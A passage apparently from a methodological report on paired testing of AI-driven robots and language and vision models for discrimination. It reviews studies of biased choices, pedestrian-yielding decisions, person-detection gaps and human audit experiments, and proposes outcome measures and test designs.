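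The two models went wrong in different ways. GPT-3.5 gave unfavourable options almost no probability for most people but a high probability for the rest, while Mistral 7B gave them a moderate probability for nearly everyone. Azeem and colleagues measured this with a uniformity score, which shows how evenly an unfavourable output is spread over the descriptions of people. The score is 100 percent if every description is equally likely to have produced the output, and 0 if a single description accounts for all of it. Mistral 7B scored at least 61 percent throughout, while GPT-3.5 scored 20 percent or less for some tasks and characteristics. The score does not measure how often the output occurs, so a delivery robot that cut in front of 1 visitor in 100, always a blind one, would score far lower than a robot that cut in front of 40 in 100 regardless of who they were.

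Both models disfavoured majority groups in the rescue task. Azeem and colleagues regard this as mostly positive, because disasters tend to harm disabled, transgender and non-white people more. They add that giving people "low" priority when "medium" was available may show a lack of care for them. Their positive view is hard to defend when a robot is deciding about one person, since being white doesn't make someone trapped under a beam any safer. A paired test should count this result as different treatment, just as it would a result against a minority. Otherwise the net measure, which subtracts cases in one direction from cases in the other, would have no clear meaning.

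The rescue sentence also gives the model no information about the person except the label. It doesn't mention an injury, a fire or how long the person has been trapped. The model can only respond to the label or ignore it, so these results probably overstate how much the label would matter among other facts. They are better evidence of a model's associations than of what a robot would do in a particular situation.

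Which option counts as unfavourable is also open to dispute. Azeem and colleagues treat "far" as the bad outcome because keeping one's distance from members of a group is a common slight. GPT-3.5 predicted that an autistic person would prefer "far". Some autistic people may want more room, so a distance that insults one person could be considerate to another.

### Choosing between two people

In a second set of tasks, the model had to choose between two people, for example whom to help with luggage in a hotel lobby or whom to ask to carry a heavy box. A model may simply favour whoever comes first in the sentence, so Azeem and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged:

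score for person A = ½ × [p(A | A comes first) + p(A | A comes second)]

A model that always picks the first person gives person A a probability of 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Averaged over both orders, each person's probability is 0.5, so the preference for position cancels out.

Subtracting one person's score from the other's gives a difference between −1 and 1. GPT-3.5 preferred to ask nondisabled people to carry the box, with an average difference of 0.98. It also preferred them for cooking dinner, by 0.67, although many of the disabilities on the list have no bearing on cooking. When the task was to help a hotel guest, it chose the disabled guest, with a difference of −0.97. Each choice might seem reasonable alone, but together they treat disabled people as needing help and seldom as able to give it.

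For race, the average in the hotel task was only 0.07 in favour of white guests, partly because opposite results cancelled out. GPT-3.5 preferred a white guest to an "African-American" one but a "Black" guest to a white one. The two terms often refer to the same people, so testing with only one of them could have shown discrimination in either direction, depending on the term.

Averaging over both orders does not remove a model's preference for particular words, and some of the descriptions used as options may be likelier continuations than others whatever the task. Such a preference may explain some of Mistral 7B's results. Azeem and colleagues report 49 average differences for the model, covering seven tasks and seven characteristics, and 44 of them favour the group with less social power. The model chose disabled people over nondisabled people to carry the heavy box, and children and older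 people over adults. It is hard to see which stereotype would produce these choices. A control sentence with no task, such as "I see a child and an adult, and I pick the", would show how much of the preference comes from the words alone.

An experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, shows the need to swap the order. A robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two human resources officers. Tom was 25 and Asian, Mary was 55 and American, and their offices were equally far away. A vision-language model received a profile of each officer and two floor plans with the routes marked in red. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, all OpenAI models from 2024, consistently sent the robot to Mary, which Liu and colleagues count as an unfair workload.

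Tom and Mary differ in sex, age and origin at once, so this is not a paired test of any one characteristic. Mary was also the second candidate, and the sample answer in the prompt scored the first candidate 0 and the second 1, so a model could have chosen her by copying the sample.

A later part of the experiment suggests that the models weren't only copying the sample. The researchers randomly altered the name, age and race in each profile before giving it to the model, so that the first officer might appear as Tom 70 percent of the time and as Mary 30 percent. The more they altered the profiles, the more evenly the models divided the work. A model that only copied the sample would have kept choosing the second officer. The models therefore seem to have responded to something in the profiles, though it is unclear whether it was sex, age, origin or the name.

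Liu and colleagues propose this scrambling as a remedy. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' average burdens, which is zero when the burdens are equal. They prove that adding enough noise to the group labels keeps this measure below a chosen limit. The proof covers labels that the robot's software passes to the model as data, but a robot that sees a visitor through its camera would receive the same information from the images.

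In a second experiment, a robot decided which of two people should get a package first. Their profiles differed only in how often they complained. Each model consistently favoured one recipient, but o1 favoured a different one from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The paper is inconsistent about which recipient each model preferred. Complaining is not a protected characteristic, although Liu and colleagues point out that cultural background may influence how readily people complain. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of a neutral rule that might burden one group more.

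### Deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian

The text scenarios of Yoldas and colleagues each describe the traffic and a pedestrian's movements in up to five sentences, based on a photograph taken from a car. The researchers chose photographs in which the pedestrian was close to the car and checked in the following frames that the person began to cross. They studied the question partly because of evidence that American drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians.

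The FairYield benchmark combines 3,157 scenarios with dozens of inserted descriptions to produce hundreds of thousands of texts. The researchers tested GPT-4o on these texts, along with three models small enough to run on a car's own computer: Qwen-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. As in the robot study, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers and took the more likely of "yes" and "no" as the model's decision to stop or drive on.

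Qwen-3 varied the most, stopping for 61 percent of pedestrians described as female and 92 percent of those whose gender was not given. Its median across all descriptions was about 70 percent. The other three models stopped nearly every time. Mistral stopped for 98 percent of women and 97 percent of men, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o stopped about half a percentage point less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, and most of its other comparisons were not significant.

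The high rates limit what the test could find in those three models. If a scene makes stopping the obvious choice, a model can favour one group over another without changing its answer. Taking the likelier answer as the decision also hides changes in probability. If a description lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.80, the car still stops, but a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 makes it drive on. Small shifts in many finely balanced scenes could therefore produce a large gap, while larger shifts elsewhere produce none. Qwen-3 may respond more strongly to descriptions than the other models, or its probabilities may be closer to 0.5 in more of the scenes. Reporting both the probabilities and the decisions would separate these explanations.

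Descriptions that combined traits, particularly gender with disability, ethnicity or age, produced some of the lowest stopping rates in Qwen-3. Azeem and colleagues found a similar pattern when Mistral 7B put the probability of an office being dirty at about 0.2 for a white autistic man and about 0.5 for a Black autistic man. A test that swaps race only among people with no stated disability would miss this kind of difference.

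### The effect of adding any description

The most striking gap in FairYield, between 61 and 92 percent, compares a text that mentions the pedestrian's gender with one that does not. The difference between women and men was significant but smaller, because Qwen-3's rate for men fell between those two figures.

Any added detail might change a model's answer, and the change can be in either direction. Qwen-3 stopped most often when it had no information about gender, while Mistral stopped less often without that information.

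A similar effect appears when researchers assign an identity to the model instead of to the person it meets. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested models on multi-step tasks with and without such identities. On most tasks, the models' performance changed whenever the prompt gave them a demographic identity, though the identity was irrelevant to the task. The performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell by up to 19 percent under racial identities. Success in simulated household tasks changed by up to 14 percent, while performance on technical tasks such as querying a database typically changed by only 2 to 5 percent.

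The right baseline is therefore a neutral description that adds as much text as the group label does. At the doorway, the tester could write "a visitor in a grey coat". Suppose that the robot waits in 92 percent of trials for "a visitor", 80 percent for the visitor in the grey coat, 79 percent for "a white visitor" and 70 percent for "a Black visitor". These figures are invented, but they show how the comparisons come apart:

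- The Black visitor against the plain version: 22 points.
- The grey coat against the plain version: 12 points, the effect of adding any detail.
- The Black visitor against the grey coat: 10 points, the effect of that particular label.
- The Black visitor against the white visitor: 9 points, the difference between the groups.

The last figure is the result of the paired test, and the others help to explain it. Reporting only the first figure would make the discrimination appear more than twice as large.

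For each characteristic, Yoldas and colleagues included a version in which it was "unclear" or "unknown", which can serve this purpose. These versions are not entirely neutral, since saying that a pedestrian's gender is unclear may suggest bad light or an unusual appearance. The disability labels provide a better check. Qwen-3 stopped most often for pedestrians whose disability status was unclear or who were "able-bodied", "normal" or "nondisabled", and least often for those who were "paralysed", "nonspeaking" or had ADHD. "Able-bodied" stands out in a description of a street scene as much as "nonspeaking" does, so the mere mention of disability status can't explain the difference. This result is therefore stronger evidence of discrimination than the better-known one on gender.

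A baseline must also rest on more than one answer. In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) told GPT-4o that it was a caregiving robot for a person with one of 138 labels, such as "Bangladeshi person" or "person with dementia", and asked for its characteristics, its responsibilities and a typical scene. The baseline was a single answer to a prompt with no label. Answers to prompts with age labels had a word similarity of 0.257 to that baseline, compared with 0.215 for disability labels and 0.160 for race, ethnicity or nationality labels.

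These numbers are hard to interpret because two answers to the same unlabelled prompt would also have differed. Whether 0.160 is low depends on how similar such answers are, which is unknown. The label itself also affects word choice, since an answer about a Bangladeshi person is likely to contain words that a general one lacks.

Korpan found that GPT-4o's answers about disabled people were less positive in tone, with a sentiment score of 0.125 compared with 0.153 for both age and race labels. These scores compare kinds of label, such as disability and race, rather than a disabled and a nondisabled person. Some difference would be appropriate anyway, since a robot caring for someone with dementia has different duties. Korpan showed that labels change how GPT-4o describes care, but did not have the model choose an action.

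### When the description contradicts the scene

All four text models in FairYield stopped less often for "paralysed" pedestrians, perhaps because the word suggests that the person cannot cross. Qwen-3 stopped for them in only 10 percent of scenarios. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95 percent, compared with at least 99.6 percent for every other disability label.

If this contradiction, rather than discrimination, is the cause, only labels that make crossing seem impossible should have an effect. That fits the results for Llama-3.1, where "paralysed" was the only disability label that stood out. But Qwen-3 also stopped less often for nonspeaking pedestrians and those with ADHD, and neither condition prevents anyone from crossing a road. The contradiction may explain some of Qwen-3's exceptionally low stopping rate for paralysed people, but something else must be affecting its rates for the other groups.

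Researchers could check for contradictions directly by asking the model, in a separate session, whether the person in the text is about to cross, and seeing whether the answer changes with the label. Yoldas and colleagues ask a similar question in their image test. In the text scenarios, it would show where the model no longer predicted that anyone would step out.

It is better to keep the doubtful scenarios, report the results with and without them, and add versions that specify how the person moves. Many paralysed people cross roads in powered wheelchairs, and a car that assumes they can't is dangerous to them. Even if a model is confused because the person is described as moving towards the road but the label seems to imply that they can't, the safe response is to stop. Comparing how often the model stops for "a paralysed person driving a powered wheelchair into the crossing" and for other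 people would show whether the original wording caused the gap.

### Scenarios counted as separate samples

FairYield's text scenarios are matched as closely as a written test allows, but Yoldas and colleagues analysed them with chi-square tests, which treat the groups as unrelated samples. A chi-square test compares how many times the car stopped for women and for men, but does not account for the fact that both totals come from the same 3,157 scenes.

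Suppose that a robot waits for the white visitor in 700 of 1,000 doorway scenarios and for the Black visitor in 680. If the two sets of scenarios were unrelated, a difference of this size would be unremarkable, and a chi-square test would find nothing significant. But the same totals can arise in very different ways:

| | Waits only for the white visitor | Waits only for the Black visitor |
|---|---|---|
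| Robot A | 20 scenarios | 0 scenarios |
| Robot B | 160 scenarios | 140 scenarios |

Robot A changed its choice 20 times, always against the Black visitor. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all 20 going the same way would be about two in a million. Robot B changed its choice 300 times, in both directions, with a small imbalance that could easily be due to chance. A chi-square test gives the same result for both robots, but they differ on a paired statistic, which counts only the scenarios where the two visitors were treated differently.

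Ignoring the pairs usually makes a test too cautious, because scenarios that lead to a stop for one pedestrian tend to lead to a stop for the other. Ignoring them doesn't undermine the large differences found for Qwen-3, but the test may have missed smaller ones in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1. The lack of a significant result for those two models is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems.

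Two other features of the analysis could make differences look more certain than they are. Some of the photographs are video frames, and several may show the same crossing, in which case they are not separate scenarios. The analysis also involves many comparisons. In FairYield, the labels for single characteristics alone form 214 pairs for each model. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about ten of these would be significant by chance if the labels made no difference. This hardly matters for Qwen-3, where almost all the comparisons were significant, but it does for GPT-4o, where only a few were. GPT-4o's half-point differences between religions are therefore tentative and need to be checked on new scenarios.

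### Photographs without matched partners

The image part of FairYield is an association test. It compares a model's decisions across the groups the model guessed for pedestrians in ordinary photographs. Yoldas and colleagues call it a self-consistency test because it keeps only photographs in which the model has already judged a stop to be necessary, so the model should decide the same way whoever is crossing.

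Some of the differences were large. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 percent of the people it classed as "fair white" and for none of those with the darkest skin. LLaVA-NeXT stopped for half of the people it classed as Indian and for less than 4 percent of people in most other groups. Two models stopped more often for groups one might expect to be treated worse. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35 percent of women and 28 percent of men, and SPHINX stopped for 20 percent of Black pedestrians and 10 percent of white pedestrians.

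The white and Black pedestrians are in different photographs, so other differences between the photographs, such as lighting, could affect the decision. In a photograph taken at dusk, a model may classify a person's skin as darker and also be more likely to fail to detect that the person has stepped off the kerb. It would then stop less often for people it classifies as dark-skinned, even if skin colour had no influence on the decision.

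Another problem is that the group labels are the model's own guesses, which may depend on clothing or on the street. Some groups may also be very small. SPHINX's highest rate was 21 percent, for people it classed as Indian, but this didn't differ significantly from the rates for other groups, probably because the model put few people in that group. Its 20 percent rate for Black pedestrians did differ significantly from its rate for white pedestrians.

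The low overall rates cast doubt on the premise of the test. The median was 30 percent for Qwen-3-VL and 1 percent for LLaVA-NeXT, even though each model was tested only on photographs it had already classified as requiring a stop. The models' later answers often contradicted that classification, so differences between groups in those answers may mean little.

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made true image pairs by changing only the faces in real photographs. They identified the design of the task as a critical factor in measuring bias. The same approach would suit a street or hospital scene if the person is close enough to the camera for the face to be visible. At a distance, researchers would also have to alter the skin of the hands and neck, since a mismatch with the face could affect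 the model's answer.

### Models that choose movements directly

The closest thing to a discrimination test of a model that controls movement directly is *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022), which tested a robot manipulation system built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. The system had to pick up blocks with photographs of human faces and put them in a box. According to Technology Networks' *Widely Used AI Model Makes Robots Racist and Sexist*, the 62 commands included packing "the doctor", "the criminal" and "the homemaker". A poster by Hundt reports 1.3 million trials.

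The system chose women as doctors significantly less often than men, and Black people as "humans" less often than people of other races. These biased choices determined which block the system moved. For most of the commands, no choice could have been right, because a face does not show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal. The poster illustrates this by noting that a robot unable to move would perform perfectly. A doorway robot that never moves, however, blocks everyone and delivers no linen.

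No comparable test of the newer vision-language-action models appears to have been published by December 2026. Some methods used on text models would not transfer, because an action model has no short list of endings whose probabilities a researcher can compare, and a label in the instruction is a poor substitute for a person in front of the camera. The tester would have to change the person in the picture, or in the room, and measure the resulting movement.

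It is also unclear how such models respond to people at all. Researchers conventionally record training demonstrations with nobody else in the workspace, and *HABIT* (2026) is a collection of robot-arm demonstrations designed to fill that gap. It trains two action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on recordings made either with or without a second person present, keeping the task, place and operator the same. This is a matched comparison of training data, and researchers could extend it by varying who the second person is. A model trained only on recordings without a second person might treat every visitor at a doorway as an obstacle, or go ahead of all of them, and a paired test would then find equal treatment. Testers should therefore include trials with no one at the door, to establish that the robot changes its movement for people before testing whether it does so equally.

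## From a chosen action to a measured movement

When a language model answers "wait" or "proceed", the tester only has to count the answers. A moving robot produces a continuous record of positions and speeds, and the tester has to decide which part of it counts as waiting. If the robot slows to a crawl, lets the visitor take a step, and then continues through the door, one person watching the video might call that a wait and another might not. If they can see the visitor, the visitor's race may influence their judgment.

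A definition based on position and speed avoids this problem. For example, the robot counts as waiting if it slows to less than 5 centimetres a second before reaching the door frame and does not move forward again until the visitor is through. By this definition, the airport cleaning robot that stopped in front of passengers and then moved into their path did not wait. The exact cutoff speed is arbitrary, but it has to be the same in every trial.

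### Outcomes, units and instruments

A delivery robot can also treat people differently in how closely it passes them, whom it serves first and whether it hands over what it is carrying.

| Outcome | Unit | Instrument | Worse for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot waits | Yes or no | Overhead camera | It goes first |
| Length of the robot's wait | Seconds | Overhead camera | It ends before the person is through |
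| Extra delay to the person | Seconds | Video timed between two lines on the floor | Longer |
| Closest distance | Centimetres between nearest surfaces | Motion capture, or a laser scanner fixed in the room | Depends on the task |
| Approach speed | Metres per second towards the person | As for distance | Faster |
| Order of service | Place in the queue when two people ask together | Time of each request and each delivery | Later |
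| Handover failures | Share of requests that end without the item in the person's hands | Video, or a weight sensor in the tray | More |
| Refusals | Share of requests the robot declines or ignores | Sound recording and the robot's task log | More |

The person's extra delay, compared with walking through an empty doorway, is usually a better main measure than the robot's waiting time. The two are easy to confuse because an eight-second wait could mean that the robot let a slow walker go first, which is good treatment, or that the person lost eight seconds standing still while the robot went through.

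Distance needs a precise definition because tracking software often reports the position of each body's centre. If a robot 60 centimetres wide passes a walking visitor 46 centimetres wide with their centres a metre apart, 47 centimetres of clear space remain. If the visitor uses a wheelchair 66 centimetres wide, the same distance between centres leaves only 37 centimetres. Measuring from surface to surface captures this difference.

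Approach speed is harder to isolate, since the gap also closes when the visitor walks. The tester should count only the robot's own motion:

approach speed = the part of the robot's velocity that points towards the visitor

and should read it at a fixed distance, say two metres, because nearly every robot slows down eventually.

The instruments should be independent of the robot wherever possible. If the robot's person detector misses a visitor, its log shows an empty doorway, and the worst encounters are missing from the data. An outside camera has a similar problem if its software tracks some people better than others, so the tester should check a sample of its tracks by hand. For outcomes that need human judgement, coders can watch a version of the video in which plain dots replace the robot and the visitor.

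### Fixing the outcomes before the first trial

An experiment on human drivers shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, recruited three Black and three white men in their twenties, matched them on height and build, and dressed them in the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. The men took turns stepping up to the kerb at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon, each timed to arrive as a new group of cars approached. State law required drivers to stop only for someone already in the crossing, so stopping for a man on the kerb was a courtesy, much as it is for a robot at a door. Two observers out of the drivers' sight recorded three outcomes, with close agreement between them, and used video to confirm what they had seen. They obtained 88 usable crossings:

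| Outcome | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% | No |
| Cars that passed before one stopped | 0.98 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Wait | 7.40 seconds | 9.79 seconds | Yes |

If the researchers had recorded only the first car, they would have found no significant discrimination, because most of the gap arose afterwards. When the first car drove on, the next one also drove on in about half of the white pedestrians' crossings and almost nine in ten of the Black pedestrians'. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car in front. A robot's software also keeps updating its decision about whether to give way as a visitor approaches, so its first decision may be the same for both visitors even if the robot then gives way to only one of them.

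Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) found nearly the opposite pattern in a follow-up study, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*. They tested men and women at another Portland crossing, before and after the city added painted stripes and signs. Waiting times did not differ by race in either phase. After the markings were added, the first car stopped for 59 percent of white pedestrians and 49 percent of Black pedestrians, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The earlier study's gap in first-car stopping was similar, at seven points, so that study may have had too few crossings to detect it.

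If researchers can choose among such outcomes after seeing the data, they can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer. Even honest researchers who test seven unrelated outcomes have about a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of finding at least one that passes the usual 5 percent threshold when there is no discrimination at all. Before the first trial, the tester should therefore write down one main outcome, its exact definition and which direction counts as worse, and label all other outcomes as secondary.

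The plan also needs rules for discarding trials. In both Portland studies, the researchers excluded crossings in which another pedestrian joined the tester. In a test at a hospital door, a nurse may walk through during a trial. If the tester decides case by case whether to discard such trials, the robot's behavior may influence the decision.

Testers should run a pilot before making the plan, because a scene can be too easy or too hard to show a difference. At the Portland crossing, a car stopped in 60 of 319 trials before markings were added and in 396 of 409 afterwards. Kahn and colleagues warn that both extremes could hide unequal treatment. In the doorway test, testers can adjust the visitor's arrival time until the robot waits in about half of the pilot meetings, then keep it fixed.

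### When more distance is worse

The new markings in Portland included a line on the road about ten feet before the crossing, where cars were supposed to stop. Stopping closer was worse here because it left the pedestrian less room. Among drivers who gave way, 71 percent stopped beyond the line for Black men, compared with 48 percent for white men and 45 percent for white women. The figure for Black women was 67 percent, but it comes from one tester because the others dropped out. A strip of tape in front of the hospital door would allow the same measurement and cost almost nothing.

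When people walk past each other, keeping further away can be the worse treatment. In a field experiment in New York, Dietrich and Sands had Black or white assistants stand on the pavement and used traffic cameras to measure how far away 3,552 pedestrians passed. Frese (2025), in *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative*, reran the analysis and obtained the same result. On average, pedestrians kept further from the Black assistants than from the white ones, by 3.43 percent of the pavement's width, or about 10 centimetres. The finding held in many, but not all, of the alternative analyses Frese tried.

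Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"*, ran a similar test in Berlin with three-dimensional video. On average, passers-by kept about 15 centimetres further from Middle Eastern bystanders in a jalabiya, a long Muslim garment, than from white bystanders in jeans and T-shirts. But different streets showed opposite patterns, and whether the overall result was significant depended on how the researchers calculated its uncertainty. The bystanders also differed in both ethnicity and clothing, so passers-by may have responded to the garment. A loose garment could also change where the software places the edge of the body, which matters when the measured difference is only about 15 centimetres.

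These studies give fair evidence that people adjust their distance by race, and weaker evidence on how much. They also show that a difference in distance has no fixed meaning. It is considerate for a robot to stop two metres from a door to let a visitor through, but if it stops two metres from someone it is supposed to hand a parcel to, that person has to come and get it.

The tester can decide separately for each task which direction counts as worse. When the robot passes someone, coming closer than a stated clearance is worse, and leaving extra room is neutral. When it hands something over, stopping beyond arm's reach is worse. These rules don't cover a robot that turns into another corridor whenever a Black visitor appears. The visitor loses no time and may not notice, but the robot is avoiding them much as the New York pedestrians avoided the Black assistants. The tester should therefore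 record turning away as a separate outcome and report differences in either direction.

### Keeping pairs that drop out

Some outcomes can be measured only if an earlier stage went well. Kahn and colleagues counted how many cars passed before one stopped, but only for trials in which one did stop. At the unmarked crossing, that left 60 of 319 trials. The average therefore leaves out the pedestrians who had the worst experience, those for whom nobody stopped. They recorded waiting time for every trial, but they also stopped the clock when the last car in the group had passed, so a wait of 28 seconds could mean either that a driver gave way or that none did.

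At the doorway, the same omission could reverse the result. Suppose each of two visitors meets the robot 100 times. In 50 meetings there is plenty of time, and the robot stops 1.2 metres from either visitor. In the other 50 the timing is tight. The robot then stops 0.6 metres from the white visitor but drives through ahead of the Black visitor. These invented figures give the following averages:

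| | White visitor | Black visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings in which the robot waited | 100 | 50 |
| Average stopping distance, when it waited | 0.9 metres | 1.2 metres |
| Average extra delay, if going second costs 3 seconds | 0 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

When stopping distance is the only measure, the robot appears to give the Black visitor more room only because the difficult meetings are missing from that visitor's average.

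Extra delay avoids the problem because it can be measured in every meeting, whatever the robot did. For a delivery, the equivalent is the share of all requests that end with the item in the person's hands. A request that the robot ignores counts as a failure, even though no handover began. HUD's 2012 housing study likewise reported its gaps over all three stages together. Later outcomes such as stopping distance are still worth reporting, as long as each average appears with the number of meetings it is based on.

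### What people and models say they would do

Asking decision-makers how they treat people would be much cheaper than sending testers. In *Still Not Allowed on the Bus* (2013), Mujcic and Frijters tried both with bus drivers in Brisbane, Australia. They had 29 testers board buses with an empty travel card, tell the driver in one fixed sentence that they had no money but needed to reach a certain stop, and record whether the driver let them ride. Letting them on broke company policy, so a free ride was purely a favour. The researchers did not tell the testers that the subject was race, and had assistants secretly watch some of the encounters.

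The testers made 1,552 requests for a free ride, dressed in casual clothes, a business suit or an army uniform. In casual clothes, white testers got a free ride 72 percent of the time, Asian testers 73 percent, Indian testers 51 percent and Black testers 36 percent. A suit raised the rate to 67 percent for Black testers and 93 percent for white testers. Even in uniform, Black testers got a free ride less often than white testers, at 77 percent compared with 97 percent.

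The main finding is simple to measure, and the gap is large. The later journal article, *The Colour of a Free Ride* (2021), reports the same 72 and 36 percent. A secondary finding was less stable. The 2013 paper reported only weakly significant evidence that drivers favoured their own ethnic group, and Warwick Business School's summary of the later article, *White passengers more likely to get a free ride, research shows*, states that the researchers found no such favouritism.

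The researchers also showed drivers at rest stops a photograph of one of the testers and asked whether they would let that person on. Of the drivers shown a Black tester, 86 percent said yes, but in the field drivers had accepted 43 percent of Black testers' requests across all three types of clothing. The survey was small because the bus company stopped it after 108 replies, and the drivers knew that someone was studying them. Still, anyone relying on it would have concluded that drivers treated Black passengers fairly.

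Language models can show a similar gap between what they answer and what they choose. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had models invent characters with a given gender, ethnicity or political outlook, 100 for each identity. The models then played each character making a choice, such as whether to leave home after a flood warning. In a separate test, the researchers described someone who had made that choice and asked the models which identity the person most likely had, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

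Three kinds of identity and four choices gave 12 cases. GPT-4o's characters chose significantly differently by identity in 11 of them, but its direct answers showed significant bias in only one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the highest and lowest groups was 0.549 for the characters' choices and 0.083 for the direct answers. GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, gave biased direct answers in all 12 cases, but its characters' choices were biased in only two.

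These results are a good reason not to accept a model's assurance that it treats everyone alike. They don't show that a robot would treat two visitors differently, because the identity belonged to the character making the choice, while a doorway test varies the identity of the visitor. The direct questions also differed in format from the character choices, because a model can avoid showing bias in direct answers by choosing "unknown", an option the characters did not have.

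The source of the disparity is more useful for robot testing. The prompt that had the model invent a character for the flood scenario also asked it to describe how likely that person was to evacuate. When Li and colleagues removed this request, GPT-4o's differences by gender and ethnicity in that scenario disappeared. The model had apparently written a stereotype into the description and then acted on it. A robot that describes a scene in words before choosing an action could do the same. If its captioning step labels one visitor "hurrying" and another "loitering", the decision step may send the robot ahead of the second visitor without using either visitor's race.

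### The same pair at four levels

A difference in how the robot moves can therefore begin well before the model chooses an action. Liu and colleagues write that a robot can disadvantage a group through classification, planning, control or interaction with people. To find out which of these causes the difference, the tester can run the same pair through the same doorway scene at four levels, each including more of the robot than the last.

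At the text level, the language model receives a written description and returns an action, as in the FairYield scenarios for cars. At the level of recorded images, the robot's own software, including detection and captioning, processes camera frames of the doorway, but the robot does not move. The frames should come from a setting like the robot's own. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one suitable collection, the Mobility Aid dataset, which has more than 17,000 colour and depth images from hospitals and other indoor settings. The dataset labels wheelchair users, people on crutches and people with walking frames, among others.

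In simulation, the planner and controller also run, so the tester can measure delay, distance and speed. Some simulators give the planner every person's exact position, which bypasses the detector. The tester has to run simulated camera images through the robot's real detector, or the test will miss any differences in how well the robot detects different people. Only a test on the physical robot includes real sensors, a real floor and a real person who may slow down or step aside in response.

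| Level at which the gap first appears | Likely source | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The language model's response to the group label | Whether the robot's captions ever mention the group |
| Recorded images | Detection, captioning or the model's reading of the picture | Detector output and captions for both visitors |
| Simulation | Timing, or the planner's weighing of small differences | Planner costs at the moment of decision |
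| Physical robot | Sensors, lighting, or how the two testers moved | Sensor recordings and the testers' paths |

A gap can also disappear at a later level. If a model favours white visitors in text but the robot's captions never mention race, visitors at the door may get equal treatment. But the bias is still in the model, and a software update that made the captions more detailed could lead to unequal treatment. Two faults can also hide each other, as when a robot detects one group later but then waits for them more readily.

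The levels differ in how many trials they allow. A computer can run thousands of text scenarios overnight, while a physical robot and two testers may manage a few dozen meetings in a day. A gap of three percentage points that is easy to detect in text may go undetected on the ward because there are too few meetings, however well a simulator predicts what happens there.

### People the robot does not detect

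A text test cannot find errors in person detection, because the text has already told the model that someone is at the door. The model may be perfectly fair to everyone it learns about, and the robot may still drive in front of the people its detector misses. Researchers usually measure this with the miss rate:

miss rate = people missed ÷ (people detected + people missed)

The evidence of unequal detection is most consistent for children. An early audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that the best detectors of the time performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street images and found significantly higher miss rates for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, with an average difference of 20.14 percent. Children fill less of the picture than adults at the same distance, which probably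 explains part of the gap.

Results are mixed on whether detectors miss women more often than men. In one collection of night-time images, seven of the eight detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* missed women significantly more often, but other collections did not show the same pattern. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds ethnicity and sex labels to a standard set of face photographs, cites one study in which women's faces were easier to detect than men's and another that found the opposite. In the face-detection studies it reviews, detectors consistently do worse on people with dark skin. For whole bodies, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which precision, the share of a detector's detections that are correct, was 2.8 percent lower for people with darker skin in low light.

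A robot may detect a disabled person but not their mobility aid. In *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people using mobility aids, cane users were the hardest to detect, and detectors often confused them with people walking unaided. A robot that makes this mistake detects someone at the door but has no basis for giving them extra time. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) reports that every model tested recognised powered wheelchairs less often than manual ones. The test set had only 47 pictures of powered wheelchairs, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

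Posture can also affect whether a detector finds a person. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors missed people more often if their legs were together, their arms were straight or they were side-on to the camera. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. Someone who pauses at a hospital door tends to stand with their legs together, and a linen trolley can hide everything below the waist. The two testers in a pair should therefore stand and walk alike, or an effect of posture may be mistaken for an effect of race.

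The result also depends on the detector's confidence threshold, the score below which the robot ignores a detection. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the overall miss rate from 7 to 61 percent for one detector, ALFNet, but only from 1 to 11 percent for Cascade R-CNN, which also had the smallest gaps between postures. The tester should use the threshold set on the working robot, since results at another setting may not apply to it.

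Most of these figures come from street photographs, often of distant people. A visitor at a hospital door is closer and usually better lit, so outright misses should be rarer. Late detection may be the more realistic danger. The distance a robot needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 0.6 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop. If it first detects the white visitor at 3 metres and the Black visitor at 1.5 metres, it can stop in time only for the white visitor. A count of missed people would show no difference, because the robot detected both. Testers should therefore record the distance at which the robot first detects each visitor.

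A laser scanner may still stop the robot in time, because it measures the distance to any object in the robot's path. But it doesn't identify the object as a person, so the robot may steer around the visitor or stop very close instead of giving way. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, warns that biased perception could lead robots to attend less to some people and respond to them less accurately. A paired test can measure whether a robot gives way less to some people, even when it never touches anyone.

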